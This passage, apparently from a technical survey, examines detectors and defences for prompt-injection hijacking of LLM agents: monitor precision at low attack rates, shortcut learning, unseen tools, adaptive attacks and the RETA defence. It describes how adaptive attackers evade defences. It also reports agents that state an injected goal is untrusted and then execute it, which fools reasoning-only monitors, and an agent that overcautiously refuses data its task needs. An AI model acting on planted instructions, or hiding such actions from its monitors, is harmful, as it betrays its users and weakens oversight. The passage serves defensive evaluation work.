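The check flagged 6 of 645 honest pairings of products. In the main comparison, deleting the offending sentence whenever the check fired stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded without a defence, and changed none of 348 honest choices. CaMeL did poorly in the same comparison because a package name always has to come from the catalogue. Its strict policy refused every honest choice, while two looser policies allowed them all but stopped no attacks.

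Louck and colleagues presented each description to the agent as a statement by its publisher, but the attack still succeeded in all 72 cases on the model they tested. The agent attributed the claim to the publisher and then relied on it. A warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the number of successful attacks only to 51. This gives operators a reason to have the monitor act on a flagged claim instead of passing the flag to the agent.

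The false-positive rate doesn't capture the harm done when the check removes a true and important warning. An honest developer who warns that someone else's package is dangerous makes the same kind of statement as the attacker, so the check will remove the warning unless the platform has given that developer authority. The check also misses false claims that publishers make about their own products. Those claims are misinformation, which only independent evidence can expose.

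Such evidence isn't always available. *ARGUS* describes a forged invoice that was the only document to give an account number, so the payment followed correctly from the evidence the agent had. *ARGUS* recommends signed records, checks with the issuer and comparisons between records. In the camera dispute, the platform instead has a rule that the buyer's evidence decides when the buyer's and seller's evidence about an item's condition conflict. A dishonest buyer could exploit this rule, but the agent can apply it without establishing who is telling the truth.

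## Detector accuracy when attacks are rare, tools are new and attackers adapt

Attacks are far more common in most tests of monitors than in ordinary use. Precision, the share of alerts that are real hijacks, is therefore higher in those tests than it would be for an operator.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Let π be the share of sessions that contain a successful hijack. Then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

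The numerator is the share of all sessions that are hijacked and flagged, and the denominator is the share that the monitor flags for any reason.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied this formula to AlignmentCheck, the monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves a goal the user set. They ran it on recorded AgentDojo sessions. With an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the judge, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of clean ones. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 sessions and 2% of them are hijacked:

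- 200 hijacked sessions × 0.900 = 180 true alerts
- 9,800 clean sessions × 0.173 ≈ 1,695 false alerts

The precision is 180 / 1,875 = 0.096, so more than nine alerts in ten are false.

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model, as the judge, AlignmentCheck flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of clean ones, which gives about 177 true alerts and 372 false ones. The published precision, which uses unrounded rates, is 0.320. The commercial judge misses slightly more hijacks than the open one but raises less than a quarter as many false alerts.

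The table applies the formula to other attack rates.

| Sessions hijacked | Precision, open judge | Precision, commercial judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 96% |
| 10% | 37% | 72% |
| 2% | 10% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

In the AgentDojo recordings, 85% of sessions were hijacked. At that rate, 97% of the open judge's alerts would be correct, so someone who saw only that precision figure would have no reason to worry.

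The estimates are also uncertain because the recordings include only 392 clean sessions. The commercial judge flagged about 15 of them, and the 95% interval for its precision at a 2% attack rate runs from 0.203 to 0.591. Some of the flags were refusals to answer, which AlignmentCheck treats as alerts. Without the refusals, the false-positive rate was 2.8%.

A precision of 0.096 can still be useful if a person reviews the alerts later. An analyst who read all 1,875 flagged sessions would find 180 hijacks, but would expect to find only about 38 in the same number of sessions chosen at random. If the application blocked every flagged session, however, it would stop one clean session in six.

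An operator could also act only when both judges raise an alert. If their errors were independent, this would leave about 159 true alerts and 64 false ones, a precision of 71%. But both judges use the same prompt, so they probably share many false alarms.

### How rare the attacks might be

The 2% rate is an assumption, and the true rate will differ between operators. Scans of the public web give some idea of how common planted instructions are, although they count pages, not agent sessions. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. This is a lower bound, since a phrase search misses unfamiliar wording. Most of the instructions came from the sites' own operators, and many were meant to deter or identify AI crawlers. In trials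 with 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text.

Google ran a similar scan and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and simple experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. An assistant that reads email from strangers may face a much higher rate of attacks than these scans suggest, because an attacker can send a message directly to a chosen victim.

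The scans also produced many false alerts. Google's first searches mostly returned harmless text, such as security articles that quote an attack. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 phrase matches in their main source, a public web archive, but only 12,075 were real planted instructions, a precision of 43%.

Classifiers that screen incoming text have the same problem. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated that one such detector's precision would fall from 0.893 when 10% of inputs are attacks to 0.431 at 1% and 0.070 at 0.1%.

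### An audit of eleven evaluations

Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors that try to identify hijacked or abnormal agents from their traces. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC. Six did not test the detector on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five did so only partially. One evaluation tested the detector against attackers who adapt to it. Abbasi and colleagues did not follow a formal search protocol, so they may have missed some work.

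To see what such evaluations hide, they trained several detectors of their own on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions covering email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Three of the detectors ignore the text of the session:

- The behaviour detector uses ten numbers, such as the length of the session, the variety of tools and the average length of tool outputs.
- The combined detector adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
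- The sequence detector is a small neural network that reads the order of the tool calls along with the ten numbers.

The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. The sequence detector had a higher AUROC (0.936) and precision (0.238), but it caught only 68% of hijacks.

### Clean sessions that look like attacks

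The kind of clean session in the test affects precision about as much as the attack rate does. AgentDrift includes hard negatives, which are clean sessions that resemble hijacks. The combined detector flagged 38.7% of these, compared with 11.8% of ordinary clean sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all clean sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The figure of 0.076 comes from a test set in which 27% of the clean sessions were hard negatives.

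A different mix can even change which judge is better. The commercial judge was far ahead on AgentDojo, but the open judge did better on AgentDrift. There, AlignmentCheck flagged 22.1% of negatives with the open judge and 31.3% with the commercial one, and its precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.073 and 0.054, respectively. The open judge may have had an advantage on AgentDrift because a model from the same family generated the sessions.

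Training a detector on difficult harmless examples helps only if they resemble the inputs it will process in use. Shire and Kim tested a detector that had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.98 on standard data but flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related topics from public sources. Adding curated difficult examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar curated prompts, but many remained on the public prompts. A security team whose ordinary mail discusses phishing can therefore expect more false alarms than a benchmark suggests.

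The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per session. AlignmentCheck flags a session if it flags any step, so every step is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of steps and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags about 10% of ten-step sessions and 39% of fifty-step ones. Detectors that screen tool outputs have the same problem. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the PIGuard detector flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, which would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

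### When half the tools are new

Companies often add tools to their agents, and a detector trained on last year's traces may not recognise them. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding some of the tool names in AgentDrift's test sessions. They define tool coverage as the share of tool calls that use a tool seen in training.

At full coverage, the sequence detector had the highest AUROC (0.936), followed by the combined detector (0.879) and the behaviour detector (0.830). At zero coverage, the order was reversed. The sequence detector fell to 0.674 and the combined detector to 0.787, while the behaviour detector stayed at 0.830 because it never used tool names. The ranking changed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so an operator whose tools are about half new could already be better off with the behaviour detector.

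The reversal happened because the detectors had not been trained to handle the inputs that new tools produced. The sequence detector has a single code for "unknown tool", but no training session contained one, so the code never acquired a useful meaning. In the combined detector, a session with no known tools produced an unusual pattern that happened to count as evidence of an attack. As coverage fell to zero, the false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% for the sequence detector and from 19.2% to 65.7% for the combined one.

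An easy remedy is to hide a random share of tool names during training so that the detector learns to work without them. A sequence detector trained this way had an AUROC of 0.943 at full coverage and 0.794 at zero coverage, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%.

The reversal may be less common outside AgentDrift, whose five domains share no tools. A similar test on AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the two simpler detectors. AlignmentCheck also relies partly on tool names, since hiding all of them lowered the open judge's AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765.

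A detector's threshold can fail even when the detector can process the names of new tools. The researchers rebuilt the published DriftNet design, which uses a general language encoder to convert the text of each step into numbers, and trained it on four domains at a time. On the domain left out, its AUROC stayed above 0.90, but the threshold set in training no longer worked. When web tasks were left out, the false-positive rate was 10.6%, compared with 0.1% in the standard test. When banking tasks were left out, recall was 34.5%, down from 79.6%.

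An operator can use local sessions to reset the alert threshold without knowing which ones are hijacks, by choosing how many alerts to accept. This limits the workload but doesn't improve how the detector ranks sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues tried it at a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector caught only 12% to 27% of hijacks.

### Learning the dataset instead of the hijack

The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the hijacks there are detectable. AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.93 with both judges.

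The trained detectors seem to have learned how each dataset was made. AgentDrift's generator used a different template for each category of session, which left traces in the wording. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary clean training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. A classifier that read the full text of each session had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift but 0.52 on AgentDojo. It did almost as well on AgentDrift with all digits removed, because many other words also indicated the category.

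Detectors can also take a shortcut on AgentDojo, because its attacks reuse five fixed strings. These strings appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no clean ones, so a plain search for them had an AUROC of 0.998. But they also appeared in 94.7% of sessions in which the attack failed, so the search detects attacks whether or not they hijack the agent.

The behaviour detector also relied mainly on a shortcut, the length of tool outputs, which an attacker partly controls. When the researchers changed that length in the attacked sessions, the combined detector's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%.

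AlignmentCheck can't use these shortcuts because its judge doesn't read tool outputs. It also separated hijacks from failed attacks better than a text classifier trained on AgentDojo. The classifier flagged 30.8% of the failed attacks, while AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% with the open judge and 6.3% with the commercial one. This supports the idea that checking actions against the request comes closer to detecting hijacks than looking for familiar text. The evidence is limited, though, because Meta evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo and may have refined its prompt there. The two benchmarks also differ in so many ways that it's unclear from the study which difference made the trained detectors fail.

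*Passing the Test You Trained On* found similar problems in 15 published detectors that screen tool outputs for planted text. With the false positive rate held at 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The 15 detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated (a Kendall correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order).

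Training on an attack's wording did not help a detector much if the surrounding text was new. PIGuard's training data included 53 of 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, but only as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Horizon-Labs' detector, which did best on agent data, was trained on text that looked like tool outputs and had no known overlap with any of the benchmarks. It caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 100% on a set of customer-service tasks.

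False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that often flagged harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo usually did the same on the customer-service tasks (correlation 0.67).

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

A fixed attack uses text written before the test, while an adaptive attacker revises the text after seeing how the defended agent responds. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences against five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones on AgentDojo. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed one.

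The table shows the worst cases for Qwen3-4B. It includes MELON, which re-runs the agent with the user's request masked, and MetaSecAlign, which trains the agent to ignore instructions in data. The last row is RETA, the researchers' own defence.

| Defence | Worst fixed attack | Worst adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
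| Prompt Guard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Sandwich | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of adapting. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so they ran on only 40 cases, which the researchers chose because the undefended agent was already vulnerable to them. The worst case rose by 11.3 points even for the undefended agent, where the attacks had no defence to adapt to.

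Against the three defences that had looked best, MELON, PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time on average and adaptive attacks 35.0%. The choice of cases can't easily explain this increase. PIGuard went from one of the lowest attack success rates in the table to one of the highest. A low success rate for fixed attacks may therefore mean only that the defence recognises those particular texts.

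### RETA

He and colleagues argue that most of these defences examine text that the attacker can rewrite, while the user's task stays the same however the attack is worded. RETA uses two stages of training to teach the agent itself to reason from that task before it acts.

In the first stage, a second model learns to hijack the undefended agent. It earns one reward for each success and another for using a strategy unlike those it has already found. Without the second reward, the attacker tends to repeat whatever works. In a pilot, the researchers trained an agent on attacks from an attacker like this, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

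In the second stage, the agent practises on the successful attacks. It earns rewards for not completing the injected task, for completing the user's task, and for reasoning that meets two conditions at each step:

1. It identifies anything in the latest tool output that tries to redirect the agent.
2. It derives the next tool calls from the user's task and not from instructions in the data.

The researchers trained RETA on shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, then tested it on AgentDojo's four other environments. The six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time with Qwen3-4B and 3.75% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% without a defence. The most effective attack succeeded 7.5% of the time on Qwen and 5.0% on Llama. RETA also reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on two unrelated benchmarks, from 58.6% to 9.1% on one and from 55.4% to 0.1% on the other.

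Variety in the training attacks seems to have contributed more than the reasoning. When the Qwen agent was trained only on fixed attacks, the hardest adaptive attack succeeded 50.0% of the time. Training on the attacks from the first stage cut this to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning and the full set of rewards cut it to 7.5%. The reasoning also helped in a separate test with simpler training, where adding it cut the success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%.

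With only 40 cases per attack, the results are imprecise. RETA's worst rate on Qwen, 7.5%, is three successful attacks in 40, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 20%. On Llama, RETA allowed nine successful attacks in 240 attacked runs and MetaSecAlign allowed 12, a difference too small to show which is better. RETA is clearly ahead on Qwen, where it allowed seven and MetaSecAlign allowed 30.

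RETA leads on Qwen, but under adaptive attack the agent completed 55.8% of user tasks with RETA, compared with 69.2% with MetaSecAlign. On clean tasks, the agent completed 60.8% with RETA, close to the 61.9% it completed without a defence. Clean tasks took 2.1 to 2.7 times as long with RETA as without a defence.

The failures also cast doubt on using an agent's reasoning as evidence. In some successful attacks, the agent correctly wrote that the planted goal was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have passed those runs. In other cases, the agent was too cautious and refused to use data the user's task required, such as a value it had to look up. The second condition may encourage this, since many legitimate actions depend partly on what the agent reads.

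Both agents in these tests were small models, and each attack happened in a single session. The researchers did not test planted text that stays in an agent's memory or compare RETA with systems such as CaMeL that fix the plan in advance.

RETA makes hijacks rarer but doesn't flag those that still occur, so an operator might still want a monitor. A larger share of that monitor's alerts would then be false. If RETA reduced hijacks in deployment as much as it did on Qwen, a 2% hijack rate would fall to about 0.18%. The precision of AlignmentCheck with the commercial judge would drop from 32% to about 4%, even though the operator would be much safer.

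### What a test has to state

A detector evaluation should report at least recall and the false-positive rate, because readers can use them to calculate precision for their own attack rate. The tester has to measure both at the same threshold, chosen before seeing the test data. AUROC alone isn't enough to calculate precision.

The test also has to define a hijack and specify how to count failed attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues counted failed attacks on AgentDojo as negatives, the AUROC of the sequence detector trained on AgentDrift rose from 0.51 to 0.65. The AUROC rose because the detector, which had not changed, gave failed attacks lower scores than clean sessions. The unit also matters, because a false-positive rate per step can't be compared with one per session.

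Readers need to know where the clean sessions came from, how many were hard negatives and how many of the tools were new to the detector. For a trained detector, they also need a list of its training data and a comparison with a simple text search, which would expose shortcuts like the five strings in AgentDojo.

Results under attack depend on what the attacker knew, how many attempts they had per case and how the tester chose the cases. Recall measured on fixed attacks is best read as an upper limit on recall against attackers who adapt. The false-positive rate doesn't depend on the attacker, so it remains valid as long as the clean traffic stays similar.

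Finally, the test needs enough clean sessions. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent clean sessions, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. With no false alarms in the 392 clean AgentDojo sessions, the rate could still be almost 0.8%. At that rate, with a 0.1% attack rate and 90% recall, only about 11% of alerts would be real. To show that at least half would be real, a tester would need about 3,300 clean sessions with no false alarms.

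Operators can collect that many from their own traffic. If attacks are rare, almost all of that traffic is clean, so the share of sessions a monitor flags is a good estimate of its false-positive rate, without any labeling. For example, with the open judge at a 2% attack rate, AlignmentCheck would flag 18.8% of all sessions, close to its actual false-positive rate of 17.3%. Recall is harder to measure because the operator needs realistic attacks on the same tools and an attacker who keeps trying.
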